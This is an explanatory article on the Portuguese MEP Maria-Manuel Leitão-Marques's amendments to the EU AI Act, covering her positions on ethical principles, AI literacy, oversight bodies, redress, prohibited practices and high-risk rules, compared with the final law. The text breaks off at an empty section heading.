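# Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques's positions on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

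## Her role in Parliament and how the AI Act was made

Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques is a Portuguese Socialist politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2 July 2019 to 15 July 2024. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal three days before she left office. She did not lead Parliament's work on the law. Her documented part in it is 353 amendments, nearly all signed jointly with colleagues, and one speech in plenary.

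Leitão-Marques, a jurist and economist at the University of Coimbra, was Portugal's secretary of state for administrative modernisation from 2007 to 2011. She was then minister of the Presidency and of administrative modernisation under António Costa from November 2015 to February 2019. In the European Parliament she sat with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group. *Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*, a profile page from FEPS, a think tank close to the S&D, lists her as head of the group's Portuguese delegation.

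She was a vice-chair of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) from 2019, a substitute on Parliament's special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, and a member of the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) from February 2022. IMCO led Parliament's work on the AI Act jointly with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), and JURI gave an opinion on it, so she could work on the text in both IMCO and JURI.

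The members with the most influence over an EU law are its rapporteurs, who draft Parliament's changes, look for a majority and negotiate with the Council, the body of national governments. Political groups also name shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for them on the file. On the AI Act the rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian from Leitão-Marques's group, for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE. A briefing by the European Parliament (2024) lists Petar Vitanov as the S&D shadow. The database Parltrack, which sorts Parliament's published records by member and by file, lists Leitão-Marques in neither role. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains only the speech and the amendments. She was a rapporteur for a different law, the ban on products of forced labour.

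### Her work on AI before the Act

Leitão-Marques took an early position on AI in June 2020, when IMCO was preparing an opinion on AI and international law. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2013(INI)* includes one of 5 June under which human dignity should be "the ultimate pattern of control" for anyone interpreting or applying the law on AI. A court or authority would then use dignity as the test when a rule about AI could be read in more than one way. Under the amendment, AI should also be used for the good of individuals, groups of users, consumers and society as a whole.

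A month later she had a negotiating role on a bigger file. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and in 2020 it was drafting such a request on the ethics of AI and robotics. JURI led, with the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur, and Alexandra Geese wrote IMCO's opinion, as the title page of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) shows. Leitão-Marques was a shadow rapporteur on the IMCO opinion, dated 8 July 2020 in Parltrack's *9 Shadow opinions of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*, which means she followed and negotiated it for her group. The opinion belongs to the whole committee, so it does not show which lines she wanted.

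Parliament adopted the request on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. In its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), Parliament asked for a comprehensive framework of ethical principles and legal obligations for the "development, deployment and use" of AI. When the Commission's proposal instead used the wording "development, marketing and use", García del Blanco, Leitão-Marques and two colleagues tabled an amendment in JURI that restored "deployment" and added a reference to ethical principles.

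Two of her other shadow roles also concerned AI, both on women's rights committee opinions by Maria da Graça Carvalho. One, from September 2020, was on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector. The other, from March 2021, was on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists 77 amendments under her name on this second file, some of them from IMCO. ITIF's *Maria-Manuel Leitão Marques*, a speaker page at an American technology-policy think tank, links her to a discussion of AI in health care on 4 February 2021.

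In her work on the special committee, she and four other Socialists co-signed amendment 826 in December 2021 to a draft report by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The paragraph they wanted to change, which appears in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), called for an "adequately resourced mechanism" to supervise the enforcement of the coming AI laws across the EU. That call was already in Voss's draft, so the idea of the mechanism was not theirs, but the amendment is evidence that the five took an interest in how enforcement would work.

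### The Commission's proposal and its risk tiers

The Commission had by then published its proposal, on 21 April 2021. In that day's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager promised rules that would intervene "where strictly needed". To do this, the proposal took a risk-based approach with four tiers, in which more dangerous uses of AI brought heavier duties for those selling or using it.

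The first tier was unacceptable risk, which the Commission proposed to ban outright. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a toy with a voice assistant that encourages children to behave dangerously. The tier also included social scoring, in which governments rate people on how they behave. Article 5 of the Act contains the bans on these uses, which lawyers call prohibited practices.

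High-risk systems could go on the market only if they met a list of requirements. Software that scores exams, for example, counted as high-risk because it can decide who gets into a school or a profession. Its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, would have to control the quality of the data, keep documentation and records, give users clear information, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The provider or an outside body would then check all this in a conformity assessment. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if its use was listed in Annex III of the proposal.

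Below that came limited risk, where the main duty was transparency. In its longer press release, reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the Commission gave the example of chatbots, whose users should know that they are talking to a machine so that they can decide whether to continue. All other systems, such as spam filters, were minimal risk and faced no new obligations. The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this tier.

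National market surveillance authorities would enforce the rules, a European Artificial Intelligence Board would help them, and a public database would list stand-alone high-risk systems. The Commission proposed voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk tier.

Much of the argument in Parliament followed from this structure. Members could try to move a use from one tier to another or change the duties within a tier. They could also try to apply some duties to every AI system, as Leitão-Marques and her co-signatories did in March 2022 before turning in June to the bans, the high-risk rules and the fines.

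### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council had to agree on one text. In Parliament, IMCO and LIBE jointly led the work, and the committees for industry, environment, culture, transport and legal affairs (JURI) sent them recommendations. Voss was the rapporteur for JURI's opinion.

The amendments that Leitão-Marques co-signed in JURI date from 24 March 2022. Benifei and Tudorache presented their own draft report in April, and members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to it, according to the European Commission. Her amendments in IMCO-LIBE date from 13 June. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that the two committees debated all the amendments on 30 June and that Benifei saw their number as a sign of the regulation's importance.

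An amendment tabled in IMCO-LIBE went directly to the members writing Parliament's text. One tabled in JURI first had to be included in that committee's opinion, the European Parliament's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2022), adopted in September 2022. In that opinion, JURI could only call on the lead committees "to take into account" its proposals.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, its changes included extending the ban on social scoring to private companies and excluding military and national security uses from the law. IMCO and LIBE then adopted their joint report, which the full Parliament turned into its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, the day after the debate in which Leitão-Marques spoke. Parliament's position went well beyond the Commission's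 text. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the position lengthened the list of bans, required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and placed duties on providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the text in closed meetings, known as the trilogue. They met in June, July, September, October and December 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. According to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, the presidents of both institutions signed it on 13 June, and it was published on 12 July. The Act entered into force in August 2024, after Leitão-Marques had left Parliament, and its rules apply in stages. The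 EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI of 2026, which delays the high-risk rules, among other changes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the amendments to the Omnibus proposal that Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026.

### What a co-signature shows

Leitão-Marques put her name to 353 amendments to the AI Act, more than on any other file. Over the whole term, her name is on about 5,550 amendments, or roughly three a day, which is more than anyone drafts alone. Members of a group share the work, with one office preparing a set of amendments and colleagues adding their names.

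The AI Act lists show how this worked. Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, the record of a German Socialist, starts with JURI amendment 310, as does Leitão-Marques's list. Of the first 22 entries on her list, 21 are also on Repasi's. The exception is IMCO-LIBE amendment 326, which suggests a fund to help national labour markets adjust to AI. At least 33 of Repasi's 385 amendments are not on her list.

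Other Socialists' amendment lists partly overlap with hers. Parltrack's *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* starts at JURI 310, as hers does, while its *201 Amendments of Marc ANGEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* starts at IMCO-LIBE 316, the second entry on her list. Her total therefore combines at least two joint efforts, one in each committee procedure, involving different groups of people.

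The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), the committee's own file, lists all four names on JURI 310, in this order: García del Blanco, Wölken, Repasi and Leitão-Marques. The order alone is weak evidence of who started the text. However, García del Blanco had been rapporteur for the 2020 ethics request, whose language the amendment echoes, and Leitão-Marques had been on the committee for less than two months. If one of the four started the text, García del Blanco is the more likely candidate.

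A co-signature is therefore good evidence that, on a given date, she was willing to put her name publicly to a particular wording. Her list differs from Repasi's, which suggests that signing was not wholly automatic, although staff may well have handled much of it. A co-signature is weak evidence of authorship, and it does not show which amendments she cared about most or what she would have given up in a compromise. A missing signature does not mean that she opposed an amendment. For the same reasons, the number of amendments a member signed is a poor guide to influence, although a high count sometimes goes with a leading post. Voss, who has 491, was both a shadow rapporteur and JURI's rapporteur.

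The committees numbered their amendments separately, so a number alone doesn't identify an amendment. JURI 310 is the joint Socialist amendment on ethical principles, while IMCO-LIBE 310, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*, is Voss's proposal to cite an opinion of the European Central Bank. Leitão-Marques's own list has two amendments numbered 325 and two numbered 326.

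Parltrack's wording can also mislead, because it runs deleted and inserted words together. JURI 319, for example, seems to impose obligations on "operatodevelopers, deployers and users". The European Parliament's file shows that the four signatories replaced "operators" with "developers, deployers and users". Most of the other words in that long amendment are the Commission's, and only a comparison of the two columns in Parliament's file shows what Leitão-Marques and her colleagues wanted to add.

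## March 2022: principles for all AI systems, AI literacy and redress

The amendments that Leitão-Marques co-signed in JURI on 24 March 2022 kept the Commission's four risk tiers but added duties for all AI systems. Anyone who developed or deployed one would have to follow ethical principles, explain in writing how they did so, and make sure their staff understood the technology. People harmed by AI would be able to complain to an authority and take that authority to court, neither of which the Commission had proposed.

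### Article 4a

The core of the package is JURI 502, which would add an Article 4a on trustworthy AI with nine principles for every AI system. A system would have to be lawful, fair and transparent; let people make informed decisions; work safely and reliably; protect privacy; use good-quality data; be traceable and explainable enough for someone to be held accountable; avoid unfair bias; keep its environmental footprint small; and limit harm to society, especially to equality and democratic processes.

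Developers and deployers would explain in a code of conduct how they took these principles into account. JURI 340 calls for these codes to be mandatory. JURI 866 lists what a company should think about when writing its code, including its staff's knowledge of AI, vulnerable people, gender equality and bias. Under JURI 871, the company would name someone to check that it followed the code. Article 4a requires a separate "trustworthy AI technology assessment".

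JURI 852, as Parltrack lists it, adds a breach of Article 4a to the grounds on which a national authority could restrict a system or take it off the market. The Commission's general fine for breaking the regulation would presumably have applied too.

The risk-based approach would have changed most for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters. A spam filter's developer, and any company that used the filter, would have had to write a code, name a monitor and complete the assessment. Under JURI 576, the company would first have had to assess whether the filter was banned or high-risk, and keep a detailed record of its answer for as long as the filter was in use. JURI 469 also defines a deployer without the Commission's exemption for personal, non-professional use. Read literally, it would have covered someone filtering their own email at home, though this was probably not the intention.

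The case for Article 4a is that a list of high-risk uses always has gaps. Personalised pricing, for example, can treat people unfairly but was not on the Commission's list. General principles would have applied to it without an amendment to Annex III. According to JURI 340, the requirements for high-risk systems already partly reflect these principles, so other systems should respect the principles too. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulators' efforts. Article 4a would have made much of the content of such guidelines binding.

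The main objection is the burden on low-risk systems. The tiers are meant to match compliance costs to risk, but a duty on every system would add costs for each one, however low its risk. It is unclear how heavy the burden would have been. JURI 866 mostly asks companies to "consider", "reflect on" or "pay attention to" a problem. A small firm could do this in a few pages, but a code like that would protect few people. The nine principles themselves are more demanding, and some are hard to check. For example, it is difficult to see how an authority would decide whether a spam filter had minimised its negative effect on society.

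JURI 671 would have let member states go beyond the EU's transparency rules, for high-risk systems or for all AI systems, as long as the national rules did not contradict or undermine the EU's. Another drawback was that a company selling across the EU could have faced different rules in different countries, which the regulation was meant to prevent.

Three months later, Leitão-Marques co-signed a different Article 4a in IMCO-LIBE. Amendment 1143 has five principles instead of nine: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, privacy and security, and social benefit. Much of the wording follows the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but with "shall" in place of "should". The amendment makes duties depend on an operator's role and the context, and drops the earlier article's mandatory code and assessment. It is stricter in one respect, because operators would have to pursue benefits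 such as lower inequality as well as avoid harm. A companion amendment, IMCO-LIBE 1148, would have required every AI system to meet EU accessibility standards for people with disabilities. The final Act requires this only of high-risk systems.

JURI's opinion of September 2022 took up the idea of principles for all AI systems. JURI 320 had said that AI brings benefits if developers follow "ethical principles". The opinion's Romanian version, the European Parliament's *Aviz al Comisiei pentru afaceri juridice* (2022), refers instead to general principles in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its recital 6a bases these principles on the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group on AI.

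Parliament's position of June 2023, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), has an Article 4a with six principles. Operators would only have to make their "best efforts" to follow them, and could do so "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The codes of conduct became voluntary again. These changes removed most of the legal force of the March 2022 text, but much of its wording survived. The position's list of what a code should cover follows JURI 866 closely, in places word for word, and standard-setting bodies would still have to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives".

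The final Act has no such article. Recital 27 cites the expert group's seven non-binding principles and encourages companies to use them when drawing up voluntary codes. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Since 2026 the Act has had an unrelated Article 4a, which allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

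### AI literacy

Of everything in the package, the AI literacy duty came closest to becoming law as written. JURI 505 has two main parts. Under the first, the EU and its member states would promote AI literacy through education and training, so that people could exercise "democratic control" over AI. Under the second, developers and deployers would ensure that their staff, and others running AI systems for them, had sufficient AI literacy, taking into account what those people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

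A nurse using software to decide which patients to see first would therefore need different training from an office worker using a translation tool. Both would learn how the system works, what it can do for them, and how likely and how serious any harm is.

JURI 341 went beyond the workplace and would have given citizens the critical thinking skills to spot harmful or manipulative uses of AI. JURI's opinion kept the references to democratic control and to citizens of all ages, "including women and girls". But it replaced critical thinking with the skills providers and users need to comply with the law, which moved the emphasis from citizens to companies.

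Article 4b of Parliament's 2023 position includes both parts of JURI 505, with few changes. The final Act kept the duty on companies as Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. The article's original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure literacy "to their best extent". The rest of that sentence is almost the same as in JURI 505. The final Act mentions democratic control only in recital 20.

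The 2026 Omnibus then weakened the duty. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A company that offers a suitable course may therefore comply even if its staff learn little from it. In recital 8, the European Parliament and Council justify the change by saying that a strict duty does not suit every company and burdens smaller ones in particular. This is much the same objection as the one to Article 4a, and here legislators accepted it after the rule had been in force for more than a year.

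Under the same recital, the Commission and member states should support companies with training, information and exchanges of good practice. This partly restores the public role in JURI 505, which the 2024 text of Article 4 had left out. The Eduverse web page *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the Omnibus's official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

### A European agency for data and AI

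Leitão-Marques had supported an EU agency for AI before the JURI amendments. In his draft report for the special committee, Voss preferred a European AI board to what he called a new and costly agency. Amendment 826 proposed the opposite in December 2021 (European Parliament, *Alterações 826*, 2021, the Portuguese version of the committee's file). Its five signatories called for an independent agency and argued that it would be the most efficient and cost-effective choice, because enforcing AI law takes expertise from many fields. The agency would review incident reports every year, issue technical guidance and help small companies.

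She signed several other amendments on the same question, but their proposals differ. Amendment 836 also proposes an agency, to avoid fragmentation between countries. Amendment 835 is a request that the Commission and member states consider a regulator that could investigate suspected violations of rights and reject sensitive uses of AI. Amendment 833 proposes a board instead. Her signatures suggest that she wanted strong EU oversight, but they are weaker evidence that she insisted on an agency. Voss and his colleagues, by contrast, kept the preference for a board in amendment 829, and a group of liberals strengthened it in amendment 830. Both groups also kept the description of an agency as costly.

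JURI 779 to 820 would replace the board proposed by the Commission, which the Commission was to chair, with a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence. The agency would elect its own chair and have its own secretariat and a permanent group of stakeholders, including trade unions and consumer groups. It would run the database of high-risk systems and supervise the EU institutions' own use of AI. People could turn to it when their national authority had not enforced their rights, or when a system operated in several countries.

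JURI 854 would also have let the agency, instead of the Commission, settle disputes between national authorities when one country took a system off its market and another objected. It would have cut the deadline for a decision from nine months to six.

Leitão-Marques's June 2022 amendments in IMCO-LIBE use the Commission's board instead. IMCO-LIBE 2745 would let national authorities ask the Commission to investigate large infringements, after hearing the board's non-binding opinion. She had not necessarily changed her mind, since the two sets of amendments came from different groups of Socialists.

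Parliament's 2023 position proposed an AI Office much like the agency. The Office would be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a management board, an executive director and a seat in Brussels. It would coordinate joint investigations, but national authorities would keep the powers to investigate.

The final Act kept the name "AI Office" but made the office part of the Commission (Article 64) rather than an independent body. Article 65 sets up a board of member-state representatives, and Article 66 gives it mainly advisory and coordinating tasks. This is largely what critics of a new agency wanted, although the board is chaired by a member state's representative rather than by the Commission.

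### The environment

The Commission's proposal named health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests the law should protect. Many of the amendments Leitão-Marques co-signed add the environment to these. IMCO-LIBE 342 says that training and running AI systems uses a lot of energy and that the resulting emissions will grow. IMCO-LIBE 338 makes sustainability a concern at every stage of a system's life, and IMCO-LIBE 343 says that data centres should be fully decarbonised by January 2050.

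These three are recitals. The binding part, IMCO-LIBE 1873, would add a new Article 15a requiring providers of high-risk systems to publish their systems' energy consumption and carbon footprint, including from training and testing. The Commission would design a standard form so that buyers could compare systems. The proposal's weakness is that a system's legal risk is a poor indicator of its energy use, so a small program that ranks job applicants would have to report while a large image generator might not.

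JURI's opinion added the environment, the European Green Deal and the EU's declaration on digital rights to recital 13, as JURI 335 had proposed. In 2023, Parliament also made environmental protection one of the law's aims, and would have required high-risk systems to be able to record their energy use.

The final Act also includes protecting the environment as an aim, but in a different place. Recital 1 of the Portuguese text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulamento da Inteligência Artificial* (2024), mentions the environment, together with democracy and the rule of law, as part of the fundamental rights in the Charter. The Act leaves out the public reporting duty. Instead, Article 40 provides for technical standards to help reduce high-risk systems' use of energy and other resources, and providers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy consumption.

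### Explanation, complaint and collective action

On redress, JURI 502 would give people affected by any AI system a right to an explanation "in accordance with New Article 71", but no amendment in Parltrack's list for Leitão-Marques contains that article. IMCO-LIBE 1153 covers explanations in more detail, and would require a deployer to explain any decision with legal or similarly significant effects when announcing it. The explanation would have to cover the AI system's role, the main factors and their relative weight, and the data about the person, including anything the system had inferred.

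Someone who believed that an AI system had harmed them by breaking the rules would be able to complain to a supervisory authority. Under JURI 884, the authority would have to hear the person, give a preliminary response within three months and decide within six. If it missed either deadline, JURI 885 would let the person go to court.

Few people would do all this alone, so JURI 886 would let a non-profit association act for them, or act without being asked if it thought a company had broken the law. JURI 887 would add the AI Act to the directive that lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. IMCO-LIBE 2781 and 2783 repeat these two proposals, and IMCO-LIBE 2785 would extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

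Parliament's 2023 position included a right to complain, a court remedy, collective actions and whistleblower protection. It dropped the six-month deadline and the separate article on associations. It also limited explanations to high-risk systems and to people who asked for them.

The final Act weakened redress further. It dropped the court remedy against an inactive authority, and Article 85 gives a right to complain but sets no deadline. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Act kept whistleblower protection in Article 87 and collective actions in Article 110.

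Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. An AI system scores her as a bad risk, an employee approves the result without looking into it, and the bank refuses her. If both sets of amendments had become law, the bank would have had to explain the refusal. She might have learned that the system gave most weight to her income, and that it had inferred from gaps in her bank statements that her income was unstable. If the gaps came from parental leave, she would have known to challenge that inference. JURI 502 would also have let her object to the decision even though an employee had approved it, because the bank relied on the system "to a significant degree". If her objection failed, she or an association could have complained. A decision would have been due within six months, and could then have been challenged in court.

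Under the final Act, a loan applicant has to ask for an explanation. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so Article 86 entitles her to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not expressly require the bank to say how much each factor counted. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fills part of this gap by letting people contest decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The result is close to the proposal in JURI 502.

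She can also complain under Article 85, but if the authority does nothing, she depends on national law to force a decision. Organisations can complain under Article 85 too, so a consumer association could do so in its own name, and under Article 110 it could sue the bank on behalf of a group of borrowers. The Omnibus has delayed the high-risk rules, so it is uncertain how much Article 86 could help her today.

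## June 2022: prohibited practices, high-risk systems and fines

The amendments that Leitão-Marques co-signed in IMCO-LIBE on 13 June 2022 would have made the AI Act much stricter. They would have banned several police and border uses of AI instead of treating them as high-risk, added consumer uses such as personalised pricing to the high-risk tier, and raised the top fine to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Lawmakers accepted some of these changes, usually in a narrower form. The table compares the main amendments, as Parltrack lists them, with the final Act.

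| Subject | IMCO-LIBE amendments she co-signed | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 1157: bans any technique likely to distort behaviour and cause harm, including economic harm | Article 5: bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | 433, 1202, 1217: mention private bodies in a recital and remove the need for unfair treatment | Article 5: covers private bodies but requires unfair treatment |
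| Crime prediction | 1222: bans predictions from profiling, personality or past crimes, including "place-based" ones | Article 5: bans predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality |
| Emotion recognition and polygraphs | 1347, 1395: ban them everywhere | Article 5: bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | 1380: bans sorting people by any protected characteristic | Article 5: bans it for a shorter list, such as race, religion and sexual orientation |
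| Brain data | 1284: bans reading or influencing thoughts against a person's will or harmfully | No separate ban |
| Migration | 1399 to 1401: ban risk profiling, forecasts used to stop crossings, and help with deciding applications | No ban; profiling and help with applications are high-risk |
| High-risk classification | 1413: every use in Annex III is high-risk | Article 6(3): exempts systems that pose no significant risk |
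| Consumer uses | 3138 to 3140, 3241: add insurance, personalised pricing and online advertising, among others | Annex III: adds only life and health insurance |
| Outside assessment | 2179: required if standards are missing or not fully applied | Article 43: the same rule, but among Annex III uses only for biometrics |
| AI at work | 2060: employers consult, inform and obtain consent | Article 26: employers inform, for high-risk systems only |
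| Impact assessment | 2079: all deployers of Annex III systems, with a six-week consultation | Article 27: mainly public bodies, banks and insurers, with no duty to consult |
| Top fine | 2828: €50 million or 10% of turnover | Article 99: €35 million or 7% |

### Manipulation and social scoring

The Commission's ban on manipulation applied only to subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, and only if their purpose was to distort behaviour. The harm had to be physical or psychological. IMCO-LIBE 1157 would have covered any technique that distorted behaviour, whatever its purpose, and would have counted financial losses as harm. Its test was whether a system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they decided differently. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices has nearly the same test, so consumer authorities already had experience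 with it.

A gambling app might learn to offer a bonus whenever a player is about to stop. The player can see the offer, the loss is financial, and perhaps nobody at the company planned it. The Commission's ban would not have covered this app, but IMCO-LIBE 1157 could have. The final Act has the same test for informed decisions and counts effects as well as aims. However, it covers techniques that are not subliminal only if they are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, so it is less certain to cover the app. Under Recital 29, ordinary, lawful advertising should not count as manipulation. It is reasonable to worry that IMCO-LIBE 1157 would have covered such advertising, since most advertising tries to change what people decide.

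Leitão-Marques also co-signed a different version of this ban. IMCO-LIBE 1170 amends the same point, but its text on Parltrack is identical to the Commission's, probably because it only deletes words and Parltrack does not mark deletions. IMCO-LIBE 1173 bans all subliminal techniques, even harmless ones. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people also has two versions. IMCO-LIBE 1176 adds characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and social or economic situation, while IMCO-LIBE 1182 keeps the Commission's list of age and disability and adds economic damage. Of the characteristics in IMCO-LIBE 1176, the final Act added only social or economic situation.

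The Commission proposed to ban social scoring only when it was done by public authorities or on their behalf. IMCO-LIBE 433 adds private bodies, but only in a recital, and no amendment on her list makes the same change in Article 5. A private scoring scheme might therefore have stayed legal. The proposed ban also applied only if a score led to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to disproportionate treatment. IMCO-LIBE 1202 and 1217 delete both conditions.

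The final Act bans private scoring in Article 5 itself, as the Council had proposed, and keeps both conditions. Without them, banned scores could have been hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Under Recital 31, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose.

### Police, borders and biometric data

The Commission had classified crime prediction as high-risk. IMCO-LIBE 1222 would have banned it. A companion recital, IMCO-LIBE 442, cited the risk of discrimination and the presumption of innocence as reasons. It is unclear how far the ban on "place-based" predictions would have reached. A map of likely burglaries might have stayed legal if it used only the dates and addresses of past burglaries, since it would not assess any person, but probably not if it used residents' criminal records.

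*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) refers to the "limited restrictive scope" of Article 5, and crime prediction is a good example. The article bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling, so police can still use software that also considers a person's past convictions, as a high-risk system. Under Recital 42, the ban should not cover analysis that does not profile people, such as software that finds suspicious financial transactions. This explains why the Act does not ban all predictive software, but is a weaker reason for allowing predictions about individuals.

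IMCO-LIBE 518 argues that emotion recognition from faces has no scientific basis and is especially inaccurate for some groups. If so, the technology is unreliable wherever people use it, which supports a general ban. But the ban in IMCO-LIBE 1347 had no exceptions, so it would have covered an app that describes facial expressions to a blind person.

Recital 44 of the final Act also cites doubts about the science, but it adds a second reason to ban emotion recognition at work and in education, which is the imbalance of power there. That reason applies at least as strongly to a police interview or an asylum hearing. Parliament's 2023 position would also have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management, where the final Act classifies it as high-risk.

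IMCO-LIBE 1380 would have banned any AI system, biometric or not, that infers people's protected characteristics or sorts people by them. An advertising system that guessed a user's gender from the websites they visited would have been illegal. The final ban applies only to biometric data, leaves out gender, disability and migration status, and has an exception for some police uses.

Her list includes the same text on brain data twice, as IMCO-LIBE 1284 and IMCO-LIBE 1402. A recital in Parliament's 2023 position mentioned AI-assisted neurotechnology in wording close to IMCO-LIBE 427, which she also co-signed. Recital 29 of the final Act mentions brain-computer interfaces only as a possible means of manipulation.

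The three migration bans would have stopped authorities from using AI to profile travellers as security, health or irregular-migration risks, except to find out what care they need. They would also have banned migration forecasts that authorities could use to prevent crossings, and AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. This last ban was so broad that it could have covered software that only helps officials approve simple cases faster. None of the three became law, probably because the Council generally wanted to keep AI available to police and border authorities. Migration forecasting is not on the final high-risk list either, although Parliament had added it in 2023.

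### High-risk systems

Amendment IMCO-LIBE 1413 makes every use listed in Annex III high-risk. The Commission had proposed the same rule, so the amendment mainly moved it to the start of Article 6. The amendment differed in substance from the Council's and Parliament's positions only later, when the Council and then Parliament added exemptions.

Under the final Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into one format could qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which rules out software that ranks applicants. The Council wanted to spare systems unlikely to cause serious harm from the high-risk rules. The exemption saves companies unnecessary work, but it relies on providers to judge their own products.

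Providers have to list the systems they exempt in a public register, which is one check on these decisions. In 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this duty. The European Parliament opposed this in its March 2026 position, and the final Omnibus keeps the duty but requires less information. The digital-rights network EDRi warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change will make it harder to track AI systems across countries.

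Several amendments add consumer uses to Annex III. IMCO-LIBE 3138 covers systems that use people's past behaviour, such as complaints, to decide whether they can use a service in future. A company could otherwise use AI to turn away customers who insist on their rights. IMCO-LIBE 3139 adds risk assessments for essential services, including insurance, and IMCO-LIBE 3140 adds personalised pricing, with an exception for small providers' own systems. EU consumer law already requires traders to disclose when a price is personalised. High-risk status would also have required testing, documentation and human oversight.

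IMCO-LIBE 3241 went furthest, by adding all AI that delivers online advertising to the high-risk list. This would have put an everyday technology in the same tier as software that ranks job applicants. If a small shop that buys online adverts counted as a user of the system, it would also have had to carry out the impact assessment that IMCO-LIBE 2079 requires.

### Outside assessment

The Commission wanted most providers of Annex III systems to do their own conformity assessment. It justified this in recital 64 by saying that outside certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of these systems. JURI 409, which Leitão-Marques had co-signed in March, would have limited this approach to the first year.

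IMCO-LIBE 2179 instead links the choice between self-assessment and outside assessment to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that fully applied them could assess its own system. An outside "notified body" would assess the system if the standards did not exist, if the provider had applied only part of them, or if the Commission had published them with a restriction. A provider could also ask for an outside assessment if it thought its system needed one.

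The case for this is that a standard gives a company something definite to check its system against. Without one, the company both interprets the law and decides whether it has complied. The drawback is that few notified bodies had the right expertise, and every Annex III provider would have needed one at first because no harmonised standards for the Act existed in 2022. IMCO-LIBE 2197 would have reduced the fees for small providers, but not the time they waited for an assessment.

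### AI at work

IMCO-LIBE 2060 would have applied to every AI system at work, including a spell-checker if employees were "subject to" it. Employers would have had to consult workers' representatives, inform the affected employees and obtain their consent. Employees who fear for their jobs may not feel free to refuse, so consent is a weak safeguard. Consultation could have protected them better, since representatives can negotiate for everyone.

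Parliament's 2023 position dropped the consent requirement but kept consultation aimed at reaching an agreement. Article 26 of the final Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives.

Two related amendments were more successful. IMCO-LIBE 325 said that the Act should not affect labour law, collective bargaining or the right to strike, and the European Parliament included it almost word for word in its 2023 position. IMCO-LIBE 891 proposed letting countries adopt stricter rules to protect workers, which Article 2 of the final Act allows.

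### The fundamental rights impact assessment

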